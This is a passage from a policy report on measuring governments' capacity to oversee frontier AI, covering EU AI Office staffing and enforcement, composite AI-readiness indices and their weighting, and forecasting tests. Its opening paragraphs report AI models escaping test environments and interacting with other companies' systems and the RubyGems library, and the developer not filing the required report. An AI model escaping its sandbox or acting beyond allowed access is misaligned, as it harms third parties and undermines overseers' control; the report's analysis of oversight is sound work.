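Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether an accidental escape into another company's systems counts as real-world testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar whom Soares interviewed,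 sees no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers would start only after the most dangerous testing was over.

A legal duty to report incidents also doesn't guarantee that a regulator hears about them. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI never filed the report the Act requires.

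### How many people enforce the AI Act?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from about 35 to 145, and all of them could be right because they count different groups. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the whole office had 145 people in six teams in July 2026. The two teams closest to enforcement had 72 people, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. In the same article, a campaigner puts the number working on enforcement at "only about 35". Stan counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models.

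A comparison with Britain can change depending on which staff are counted. An older, undated article in the European Business Review gave Britain's institute more than 150 staff and the AI Office about 30 working on the Act, and concluded that Britain had five times the EU's capacity. That compares a whole British organisation with part of a European one. Using the 2026 size of the office's two enforcement teams would reduce the ratio to about two to one. The jobs also differ, because the EU's 34 compliance staff do legal work that no statute authorises Britain's institute to do.

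Planned posts need the same caution as announced budgets. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which probably dates from 2025, counted more than 125 staff and reported plans to add 35 by the end of that year. Those hires would have brought the office to at least 160 staff, but it had 145 in July 2026. The Commission has since proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 are filled in the two enforcement teams, those teams will have 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

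One important vacancy shows how slow an office can be to bring in expertise. In May 2025, three months before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty (Euronews, 2025). By August 2026, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, held the post.

### What counts of laws and strategies miss

Governments publish AI strategies much faster than they build offices like this one. Stanford HAI tracks which countries have a national strategy, using data from the consultancy Oxford Insights, and warns that the results show "policy intent rather than actual progress". A country can be counted as having a strategy without hiring any inspectors. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies.

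The number of AI laws is a weak measure of a government's power to oversee AI, because laws that limit regulators count the same as laws that regulate developers. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 includes both California's SB 53, which makes developers disclose safety information, and Montana's Right to Compute Act, which protects people's use of computing power from government restrictions. The total also depends on the counting method, since the EU's AI Act would count as one law, or as 27 if an analyst credited it to every member state.

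Such counts can also miss laws that regulators use to oversee AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, which is not an AI law.

Counts of parliamentary activity are an even weaker measure of enforcement. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Over the same period, Congress passed no general law on frontier models. Industry supplied 37% of the 2025 witnesses, so part of the rise may reflect lobbying.

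Prabhakar and colleagues offer a better way to compare laws. They score each government's whole set of rules against fixed criteria and link every score to the provision that supports it. This method would distinguish California's law from Montana's. As they make clear, it still assesses only what is on paper, so South Korea's power to fine would get the same score whether the government used it every week or never.

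### General measures of government quality

Forecasters who lack data on AI regulators sometimes use general measures of how well a country is governed. The best known, the World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator, covers the quality of public services, policymaking and the civil service, including its independence from political pressure. The ratings come from surveys of households and companies and from experts at businesses, charities and public bodies.

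In the indicator's long-standing method, each rating is a noisy measure of one hidden quality, *g*. Once all the ratings are on a common scale, the estimate for a country is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum_k y_k / \sigma_k^2}{1 + \sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

where *y<sub>k</sub>* is the rating from source *k* and *σ<sub>k</sub>*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of that source's errors. More reliable sources therefore get more weight, and the 1 in the denominator pulls countries with little data towards the world average of zero.

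Suppose one source rates a country at 1.0 with an error variance of 0.25, and another rates it at 2.0 with a variance of 1. The estimate is (4 + 2) ÷ (1 + 4 + 1) = 1.0, and the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7. Many countries' intervals overlap, so small differences in rank mean little. The method also estimates a source's reliability from how well it agrees with the others. If most experts share a mistaken impression of a country, the method gives less weight to the rating of an expert who disagrees.

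The UN's E-Government Development Index is a simple average of three scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{EGDI} = \frac{\text{online services} + \text{telecoms infrastructure} + \text{human capital}}{3}$$

Assessors base one score on what people can do on government websites, and the other two scores draw on figures such as internet use and years of schooling. A country that raised its infrastructure score from 0.6 to 0.9 would gain 0.1 overall, even if phone companies had built the networks without any help from the government.

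Running online public services and supervising frontier AI developers share some requirements, such as competent engineers and secure systems. A government that can't protect its tax records probably shouldn't hold an unreleased model's weights. A very low e-government score is therefore useful evidence of weak capacity to oversee AI, but a high score is much less informative. Denmark came first in the UN's 2024 ranking and Britain seventh, but Britain's body for testing AI models is much larger than Denmark's. Neither measure covers access to models or the power to stop a release. Both rate only countries, so neither includes the European Commission, which holds the EU's powers over frontier developers.

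*The Chancellor Trap* finds that higher state capacity and more digital administration are associated with fewer publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024, after allowing for growth in each country's AI industry. This doesn't show that either measure predicts good oversight. Capable governments may prevent failures, or they may resolve them internally before the public hears of them, and the paper's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

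### Developers beyond the border

A government with strong powers may have few frontier developers in its territory. Most of the companies that matter to the AI Office have their headquarters in the United States, whose federal government has no comparable statute. California has many of these companies and a law of its own, but that law doesn't let the state block a model's release. China has both strong powers and several leading developers within its borders, which makes its orders much easier to enforce.

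The EU regulates foreign AI companies through its market. The business news outlet Yicai explains that they must obey the AI Act if they offer their AI in Europe. Fines depend on worldwide turnover. Companies have a strong reason to comply because few would willingly give up the European market. But a model withdrawn from Europe would still be running in America, where a rogue agent could attack a European company over the internet. Ordering a withdrawal also wouldn't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

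Inspecting a foreign company is harder than fining it. The EU's recent amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, give the AI Office all the powers of a market-surveillance authority when it supervises certain AI systems, according to a European Parliament summary. Under EU product law, these powers include unannounced inspections of business premises. EU officials could use them to inspect an office in Dublin, but they cannot enter a laboratory in San Francisco on their own authority.

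Foreign governments can also make enforcement politically harder. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A forecaster who read only the AI Act's text would miss this pressure.

Google DeepMind's London headquarters is subject to British law, but Parliament has not given any regulator a specific power to stop the company from releasing a model. Passing a law to grant that power would probably be quicker than attracting a frontier developer, so Britain could gain oversight capacity faster than most countries that don't have such a developer.

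### Can trust replace legal powers?

Some people think governments learn more through technical skill and voluntary cooperation than through legal compulsion. Companies may show unreleased models to a laboratory they trust and discuss faults openly, but respond through lawyers to a regulator that could use the same information to fine them. On this view, giving Britain's AI Security Institute the power to punish developers might reduce the access that makes it useful.

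Britain's record supports this argument. Its institute had no statutory powers when it examined Claude Mythos before release, and its reputation seems to have attracted some developers. By contrast, the EU's legal powers had produced mainly letters by December 2026, and they did not make OpenAI report the RubyGems incident.

But the comparison is biased against legal powers, because Britain's institute opened in 2023, while the AI Office had been able to enforce its rules for only four months. Britain's head start and larger technical team could explain much of its better access. Christoph's account also suggests that legal powers can encourage cooperation. The law gives developers more reason to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, because those that sign can expect more trust from the Commission and the rest can expect more requests for information.

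The two approaches differ most clearly when a company provides too little information or access. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the EU, and when the office found them inadequate, it could demand more under threat of a fine. If a developer gave Britain's institute too little information or too few days with a model, the institute would have to negotiate or ask ministers for help. Britain has probably learned more about frontier models so far through voluntary access, but there is no evidence that such access could stop a release that the developer was determined to make. A forecaster should therefore consider Britain more likely to find a dangerous capability early, and the EU more likely to compel a developer to act.

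### Countable signs of working oversight

Enforcement leaves records that outsiders can count. The table shows some useful counts, with figures for the AI Office up to 6 December 2026.

| What to count | AI Office | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement posts filled | 72 people in July; 38 more posts proposed | New staff may work on copyright or labelling |
| Information requests | More than 30 providers in the first round | A routine letter counts as much as a searching one |
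| Cases opened and closed | No formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic | A quick closure may mean a weak settlement |
| Response time | One month or 11 weeks after the Hugging Face incident became public | The result depends on which request counts as a response |
| Incidents that developers reported | At least one required report missing | Nobody can count incidents that stay secret |

The two response times come from different letters. The August requests went to developers in general and covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. They were sent 29 to 35 days after OpenAI confirmed the incident. On 9 October, 75 to 81 days after OpenAI's confirmation, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Anyone writing a forecasting question would need to specify in advance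 which letter counts as the response.

The number of requests also mixes different subjects. The first round covered both copyright and safety, and only developers of models with systemic risk received the extra safety questions, according to Mätzler. If the Commission judged the office by its total cases, officials could raise the count by pursuing simple copyright failures while leaving a difficult safety case untouched. Counting safety cases separately would make that harder.

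Deadlines are a useful metric because governments set them before knowing whether they will meet them. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name a single contact point for the national authorities that enforce other parts of the AI Act. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had notified the Commission, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai. The same law applied to all 27, so counting laws would have shown no difference between them.

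Britain's voluntary system has no fines or formal demands to count, so it needs other metrics. The most useful would be the share of major frontier models that its institute tested before release, the number of days it had with each model, and how often developers refused its requests. A fall in access after an unfavourable report would be strong evidence that the institute needed legal powers.

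## Why national AI rankings disagree

Newspapers and ministries often quote composite indices because few people have time to weigh chips, researchers, test reports and legal powers separately. Different indices can rank the same country dozens of places apart. Building a small index shows how much a country's rank depends on choices that readers rarely see.

### An index of three indicators and four countries

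The latest Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), scores 195 governments out of 100 in six areas. The table uses three of those areas as the raw indicators for a new index.

| Country | AI infrastructure | Governance | Public sector adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 72.49 | 92.27 | 68.93 |
| China | 78.36 | 91.14 | 49.02 |
| Estonia | 54.29 | 90.00 | 99.63 |
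| India | 63.31 | 64.03 | 79.07 |

Most indices rescale their indicators first, because nobody can sensibly add patents to megawatts. A common method gives the lowest country 0, the highest 100 and the rest a score in between:

$$x = 100 \times \frac{\text{country's value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

Britain's infrastructure score becomes 100 × (72.49 − 54.29) ÷ (78.36 − 54.29) = 75.6. Multiplying each rescaled score by a weight and adding up the results then gives the overall score. The last two columns below use different weights for infrastructure, governance and adoption, in that order.

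| Country (calculated) | Infrastructure | Governance | Adoption | Weights 60/20/20 | Weights 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 96.0 | 0 | 79.2 (1st) | 39.2 (4th) |
| Britain | 75.6 | 100 | 39.3 | 73.2 (2nd) | 58.7 (2nd) |
| Estonia | 0 | 92.0 | 100 | 38.4 (3rd) | 78.4 (1st) |
| India | 37.5 | 0 | 59.4 | 34.4 (4th) | 43.1 (3rd) |

Changing the weights moves China from first to last, even with the same data. If governance keeps its 20% weight, China leads when infrastructure gets more than about 51%, Britain leads between 34% and 51%, and Estonia leads below 34%. Someone who wanted any of the three to rank first could reasonably defend the weights required.

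Rankings also depend on which countries are included. With equal weights, China scores 65.3 and Estonia 64.0. Adding Eritrea, which has the lowest value on all three indicators, widens the range of every scale. Estonia then leads China by 84.0 to 82.6, although neither country's own data has changed. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rescaling formula for Stanford's index, so its scores also depend on which countries are in the sample.

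### How strength in one area hides a gap in another

China came first under the 60/20/20 weights despite scoring zero for adoption. That zero means only that China had the lowest adoption of the four, but a complete absence of adoption would count the same in a weighted sum. With those weights, each extra point for infrastructure offsets three missing points for adoption.

When an index mixes development with oversight, a high score in one can offset a low score in the other, which is a serious problem. If development has 80% of the weight and oversight has 20%, a country that scores 100 on development and zero on oversight would get 80, ranking above a country that scores 75 on both.

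A geometric average multiplies scores instead of adding them:

$$G = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_n^{w_n}$$

The country without oversight would now score 0 (100<sup>0.8</sup> × 0<sup>0.2</sup>), and the balanced country would still score 75. This method may be too harsh, since a single zero caused by missing evidence would make a country's total score 0.

In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested both a weighted sum and a geometric average. So many scores were zero that they added 50 to each score before taking the geometric average and subtracted 50 afterwards. Even so, switching to the geometric average was among the changes that altered their rankings most. They kept the weighted sum, which gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 30% to background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to the work of civil society groups.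 A country where no such groups work on AI therefore loses at most 10 points.

The index has one safeguard to keep a country's strengths from hiding a failure. If researchers document that a government has used AI in a way that poses an unacceptable risk to human rights, such as social scoring, the country loses 4% of its final score, or 10% if there are four or more cases. The penalty is still mild, because a country with 80 points and four documented cases would keep 72.

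### What the main indices set out to measure

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts AI indices into two groups, one covering development, adoption and preparedness, and the other covering governance, ethics and democratic values.

Stanford's tool belongs to the first group and measures "vibrancy", meaning the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. The 2024 edition combines 42 indicators, including papers, patents, investment and supercomputers. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median by default, but users can set their own. The team thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but gave them less weight because the data covered some countries poorly.

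The news company Tortoise created the Global AI Index, which ranks countries' AI capacity by implementation, innovation and investment. According to Taiwan News, The Observer now publishes the index, which covers 93 countries and uses 108 indicators.

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) AI preparedness index assesses how well an economy could cope with AI. It covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and regulation in 174 economies, according to Anadolu Agency's *IMF releases AI preparedness index for 174 countries* (2024).

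Oxford Insights used to measure how ready a government was to use AI in public services. Its 2025 index measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", so it also covers the wider economy, computing power and resilience to harm.

The AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation Index) and the Global Index on Responsible AI belong to the governance group. AGILE uses 43 indicators to rate up to 40 countries on their AI development and on their governance environment, instruments and effectiveness. The Responsible AI index takes a human rights approach. Its researchers look for laws, policies, government projects and civil society work in 135 countries and territories, but the index doesn't assess whether any of these are effective. None of its 38 indicators measures how many model testers a government has or what access it has to unreleased models, so even this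 index provides little information about oversight of frontier developers.

India's position varies widely across rankings. The middle column comes from *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), which compares seven indices, mostly using editions from 2023 and 2024.

| Index | India in Levy Yeyati's data | India in the latest edition found |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 4th of 36 | 3rd |
| Tortoise, now The Observer | 10th of 83 | Below 16th of 93 |
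| Oxford Insights | 45th of 183 | 27th of 195 |
| IMF | 65th of 191 | – |
| AGILE | 34th of 40 | – |
| Responsible AI | 25th of 138 | 46th of 135 |

Levy Yeyati measures the disagreement by subtracting a country's best rank from its worst. The gap is 61 places for India (65 − 4), 31 for China, 30 for Estonia, 12 for Britain and 4 for the United States. But this measure is misleading when the lists have different lengths. India ranks above 66% of the economies on the IMF's list but only 15% of the countries on AGILE's. The sharpest disagreement about India is therefore between Stanford and AGILE, even though their ranks for it are only 30 places apart.

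Most of these positions are easier to understand once it is clear what each ranking measures. Stanford's default ranking uses national totals, which favours a country with a very large number of engineers. The IMF assesses skills and infrastructure across the whole economy, where India's average is much lower. A forecaster could reasonably use Stanford's ranking to study Indian AI start-ups and the IMF's to study Indian office workers.

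A country can rank high and still score far below the leaders. India placed third in Stanford's latest ranking with a score of 21.59, compared with 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China*. India's score was much closer to that of Britain, which placed fifth with 16.64.

### How closely the scores agree

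Levy Yeyati also calculated how closely the scores in each pair of indices move together, using Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like rank correlation but compares scores rather than ranks. The average was 0.47 across five indices: the four development and preparedness indices above and the OECD's Going Digital index. It fell to 0.33 when AGILE and the Responsible AI index were included.

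A correlation of 47% doesn't mean that two indices agree 47% of the time. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the share of country pairs that two indices put in the same order is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. A coin toss would give 50%.

| Indices compared | Correlation | Country pairs in the same order (calculated) |
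|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
| Average of five indices | 0.47 | 66% |
| Average of seven indices | 0.33 | 61% |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 | 52% |
| Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 | 36% |

Levy Yeyati compares the weakest correlations to flipping a coin. That is fair for Tortoise and the OECD but too harsh for the average pair of rankings, which would agree on about two out of three comparisons.

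The paper's text attributes the fall to 33% to both added indices, while a note in its appendix mentions only AGILE. The text is probably right, because if AGILE alone had lowered the average that far, its correlations with Tortoise, Stanford and the OECD would have to average about −0.3, even though it correlates at 0.50 with Oxford Insights and 0.72 with the IMF. The appendix also lists the United States as 17th in Stanford's ranking, but with a far higher score than the countries listed second, third and fourth.

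### Does a low average mean the indices are bad?

One of the five indices in the average, the OECD's Going Digital index, isn't about AI. It covers matters such as internet access and digital skills, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges. Removing just its correlation with Tortoise would raise the average from 47% to about 52%.

Differences in coverage also lower some correlations. Two indices are more likely to agree that Singapore is ahead of Chad than on whether it is ahead of South Korea. Oxford Insights and the IMF cover most of the world, so their comparison includes many pairs of countries that are far apart. Stanford covers only 36 countries, most of them active in AI. If scores in such a group were a third as spread out as in the whole world, a correlation of 0.93 would fall to about 0.64, even if neither index became less accurate.

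Wealth may explain much of the 0.93 correlation between the IMF's and Oxford Insights' scores. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, national income per person and whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean together explain 43% of the variation in the IMF's scores and 39% in Oxford Insights', but only 3% in Stanford's. The IMF and Oxford Insights also both give points for digital infrastructure, where their scores correlate at 0.92. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that either index measures something specific to AI.

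Indices that measure different things should disagree. The negative correlation between the Responsible AI index and Stanford's vibrancy ranking suggests that, among the countries both cover, those with more AI activity tend to score lower on rights-based governance. If both measures are sound, that is useful information, and averaging them would hide it.

This defence is weaker where indices use the same label. Levy Yeyati compared the innovation and research scores of six of the indices and found an average correlation of 0.58. Correlations between pairs range from 0.86 for Tortoise and Stanford to 0.02 for Stanford and the IMF. National income per person correlates at 0.70 with the IMF's innovation score but at 0.01 with Stanford's research score, so the two scores very likely measure different things despite their similar names.

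Governance scores show a different pattern. The figures below are averages of the correlations in Levy Yeyati's appendix, excluding comparisons between parts of the same index.

| Scores compared (calculated) | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Innovation and research, six indices | 0.58 |
| Governance: Tortoise, Oxford Insights, IMF, Responsible AI | 0.64 |
| Governance: AGILE with each of those four | 0.17 |

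Four of the indices agree about governance slightly more than the six do about innovation, and AGILE is the exception. Within AGILE, countries that score higher for "governance environment" tend to score lower for "governance instruments" (correlation of −0.34) and "governance effectiveness" (−0.23). The overall AGILE score averages out these differences, so the component scores are more informative.

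Agreement among the other four is only mild reassurance, because they can all give credit for published strategies and laws.

### What happens when the weights change

Levy Yeyati compared finished indices. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, instead took one index apart. They used Tortoise's 2023 data for 62 countries, with these weights:

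| Part of the index | Weight |
|---|---|
| Research | 26% |
| Commercial ventures | 24% |
| Talent | 15% |
| Development | 14% |
| Infrastructure | 11% |
| Operating environment | 6% |
| Government strategy | 4% |

Research and commercial ventures make up half of the index's total score. Countries that score well on one usually score well on the other (the correlation is 0.86), so the index largely counts the same strength twice. Government strategy can change a country's score by at most 4 points out of 100.

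Campello and colleagues drew many random sets of weights, calculated every country's score with each set, and ranked one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the sets. In another test, they used only random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, so research always counted most and government strategy least.

| Country | Tortoise's rank | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
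|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | Below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Only the top three places are secure in both tests. Canada and South Korea swap places if one percentage point of weight moves from the operating environment to infrastructure. A newspaper report that South Korea had "overtaken" Canada could therefore reflect only a small change in weighting.

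Completely random weights are a severe test, because they include combinations that no expert would choose, such as giving most of the weight to the operating environment. Britain falls to seventh only with those combinations, so anyone who accepts Tortoise's order of importance can still rank it fourth. South Korea's position is much less certain, since it ranges from fourth to ninth across the two tests.

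The Responsible AI index reports the uncertainty in its rankings. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking with 15 combinations of weights and rescaling methods, then dropped each country's best and worst results. The United States ranks 27th (21st to 33rd), China 42nd (40th to 72nd) and India 46th (37th to 55th). The ranges for China and India overlap, so their order isn't settled. The true uncertainty is wider, because these ranges leave out the geometric averages.

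### When a new edition changes the past

Comparing ranks from different years adds another source of error. The 2024 edition of Stanford's tool ranked Britain third for 2023. The next edition ranked it sixth for the same year, according to Outlook Business. Stanford's page for *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024* describes "refined indicator coverage, and a streamlined indicator set" in the later release, which probably explains the change. Comparing the two published editions would suggest that Britain fell from third to fifth, but the newer data show it rising from sixth to fifth.

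China rose from 23rd to 8th in Oxford Insights' ranking between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of Chinese capabilities, but they also changed the question the ranking is meant to answer, so the change in rank doesn't show how much China improved. They think the ranking still understates China's position because its government is less transparent and outsiders have little access to data on how it uses AI. That may explain why China scores 49.0 for public sector adoption, less than Rwanda's 53.6.

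Oxford Insights also published incorrect scores and ranks in December 2025 and replaced them the following month.

### Investing for the index

Rankings can also change what governments do. Levy Yeyati argues that some "invest for the index", spending money on whatever raises their score instead of on what their citizens need.

The best evidence that officials care about rankings is that some governments set targets for their rank. According to Levy Yeyati, Saudi Arabia's 2024 data and AI strategy aims for the top 15 countries in AI and the top 10 in an open-data index. These targets don't show that officials spent money differently because of the rankings. Whether Saudi Arabia has met its AI target depends on the index, because it is 15th in Oxford Insights' latest ranking and 67th in the Responsible AI index.

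The other examples are weaker. Levy Yeyati suggests that the United Arab Emirates created AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to climb innovation rankings, but does not demonstrate that motive. A government that wanted a strong AI industry would recruit talent anyway. Levy Yeyati also mentions Latin American governments that published AI strategies, often in English, while budgeting almost nothing to carry them out, but calls this evidence anecdotal. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), the Inter-American Development Bank's version of the paper, says only that flaws in the indices "might" encourage such behaviour.

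Governments have an incentive to publish documents because doing so can raise their scores, though there are few clear examples of governments publishing for this reason. In the Responsible AI index, a non-binding guideline that applies to both government and business earns at least 7 of the 22 points available for a policy topic. If one document counted for all 17 policy topics, it would add about 19 points to a country's score out of 100 (7 ÷ 22 × 60), even without evidence that anyone followed it. Laws and government projects earn more points, so a government would need more than a guideline to reach a top rank.

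Oxford Insights invites governments to submit examples of their work as evidence for the next edition of its ranking. This may correct omissions, but it favours governments with staff to prepare a submission. In the 2025 edition, Egypt and Serbia scored 100 for policy capacity and Switzerland scored 39, although Switzerland was well ahead of both in AI development and diffusion.

A researcher could show that a government was investing to raise its rank by checking whether measures that are cheap to improve rose after it set a target, while expensive or unscored ones stayed flat. None of Levy Yeyati's examples makes this comparison. Chasing a rank could also do some good if the index rewards things the country needs. It would be good if a target led a government to hire model testers, for example, but these indices give governments little reason to hire them.

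Levy Yeyati's proposed alternative would let each country choose which goals to measure and how much weight to give them, and would publish progress towards those goals without ranking countries. Governments would have less reason to chase a higher score, although they could still choose easy goals. Forecasters could not use the results to compare countries, because each country would have its own index.

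## Testing the measures as forecasts

An index or a chip count helps a forecaster only if it would have predicted something. To test that, the forecaster picks an outcome, a source and a date, such as the number of notable models that Stanford HAI will credit to each country for 2025. The forecaster then turns the indicator's value from before that date into a forecast and compares it with a baseline forecast that nothing will change. If the indicator's forecast is no more accurate than the baseline, the indicator adds nothing.

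For yes-or-no events, the usual measure of error is the Brier score:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and judging a method well requires averaging its scores over many questions.

Many public claims about national AI capacity are too vague to score. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). By July, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested two leading Chinese models with downloadable weights and put them four to seven months behind the frontier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on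 Cyber?*). An October estimate of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) fits Amodei's range better. But Amodei named no test, so nobody can say whether he was right.

### Predicting the 2025 model counts

In its February count for 2025, Stanford HAI credited the United States with 50 notable models, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Britain, Canada and France with one each. The top three countries had higher totals in the April count but stayed in the same order.

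Britain, Canada and France tie on these counts, so an indicator's rank correlation with the counts depends only on where it places the United States, China and South Korea. If an indicator ranks the United States first and China second, the correlation is 0.94 with South Korea third, 0.82 with it fourth, 0.70 with it fifth and 0.58 with it last.

| Indicator | Top two | South Korea's place | Correlation with 2025 counts (calculated) |
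|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models in 2024 ("no change") | United States, China | Joint 4th | 0.77 |
| Population | China, United States | 5th | 0.64 |
| GDP | United States, China | 6th | 0.58 |
| Private AI investment, 2013–24 | United States, China | 6th | 0.58 |
| AI researchers | China, United States | Very probably 6th | 0.52 |
| Compute | United States, China | Unknown | 0.58 to 0.94 |
| Public AI money | Assumed to be the same two, in either order | Unknown | 0.52 to 0.94 |

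The no-change forecast uses the 2024 counts that Stanford HAI published in April 2025: 40 for the United States, 15 for China, 3 for France, 1 each for Canada and South Korea, and 0 for Britain. It is more accurate than every indicator whose value is known. Private investment is no more accurate than GDP and slightly less accurate than population, even though population is not a plausible measure of AI capacity.

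Some rows rest on limited data. In the 2025 edition of Stanford's index, South Korea's private investment since 2013 was $9.0 billion, just behind France's $11.1 billion. In the researcher row, China's first place comes from Digital Science's estimate, while South Korea's total of about 6,200 comes from Zeki's density figure. Zeki's data are also from the outcome year, so they don't meet a strict standard for forecasts. For compute, the cluster database covers too little of the world's hardware to show where South Korea ranks among the four smaller countries.

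Public budgets are an even worse measure because countries' totals are hard to compare. South Korea's national AI budget for 2026 is worth about $6.7 billion, which would rank it above the United States, where Stanford HAI found $5.9 billion in federal AI contracts, grants and similar agreements for 2024. The South Korean budget mainly funds industrial policy, while the American total comes from a keyword search.

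Six countries are too few to prove much. There are 120 ways to place the United States, China and South Korea among six positions, and 15 of them give a correlation of 0.58 or higher, so a random ordering would do at least as well as private investment one time in eight. The comparison also includes only countries that produced models, so it can't show whether an indicator gives a high rank to a country that produced none.

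Most of these results depend on South Korea, whose own result depends on one company. LG's research arm released four of the country's five models in Stanford HAI's February count. No national indicator could have predicted LG's release schedule, and without the company's 2025 models, South Korea would have tied with Britain, Canada and France.

### One London laboratory changes the result

Stanford HAI says it counts a model for a country if at least one of the model's authors works at an institution based there, so some models count for several countries. Yet Britain has only one model for 2025, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

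The underlying country labels seem to have changed. Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025 lists Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Its later table, with models up to May 2026, lists it under the United States alone.

The organisation table credits Google with 12 notable models in 2025, including Google DeepMind's work. If Britain shared the credit for five of them, it would have six models, more than South Korea's February total. This change in attribution alone would raise the correlation between private investment and the model counts from 0.58 to 0.81.

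A forecaster also has to know which edition a number comes from. Stanford HAI reports that model releases fell in every major region in 2025, although the published count for America rose from 40 for 2024 to 50 for 2025. The two counts come from different editions, and Epoch AI kept adding 2024 models to its database after the earlier one appeared. In the February copy of the database, the world total falls from 98 for 2024 to 95 for 2025.

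### The largest miss

In 2025, recorded private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's. By March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. Anyone who had used investment as a measure of model quality would have greatly overestimated the American lead.

A percentage lead depends on where a scale starts, though. Stanford's previous edition took this comparison from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2026 figure has the same basis, with ratings near 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points. The chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

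$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where *d* is the difference in points. For 40 points it is 56%. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every vote as it was and cut the lead to 1.6%. Votes on everyday questions may also hide real differences, because two models can both answer an easy question well.

The measures differ even on which country has led. *Inside the AI Index*, a Stanford summary (Lynch, 2026), reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

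Measuring the capability gap in months is better than using percentages because it allows a comparison with inputs. China has about one-seventh of America's compute. If American compute grew at the world rate of 3.3-fold a year, it was at China's present level about 20 months ago (ln 7.2 ÷ ln 3.3 = 1.65 years). If capability depended on compute alone, Chinese models should be about 20 months behind. The expected lag is longer if growth is slower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which would give a lag of 26 months.

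The same calculation for private investment, which Lynch reports grew by 127.5% worldwide in 2025, gives a lag of nearly four years. So compute overstates China's lag roughly threefold, and private investment by much more.

### Why China is closer than its inputs suggest

Investment figures underpredict China's performance partly because they leave out state money. Chinese government guidance funds have put an estimated $18 billion a year into AI companies, and including that money cuts the American advantage in investment from 23:1 to about 9:1. But the missing money can't explain why China also outperforms its share of compute, because chip counts already include chips that the state paid for.

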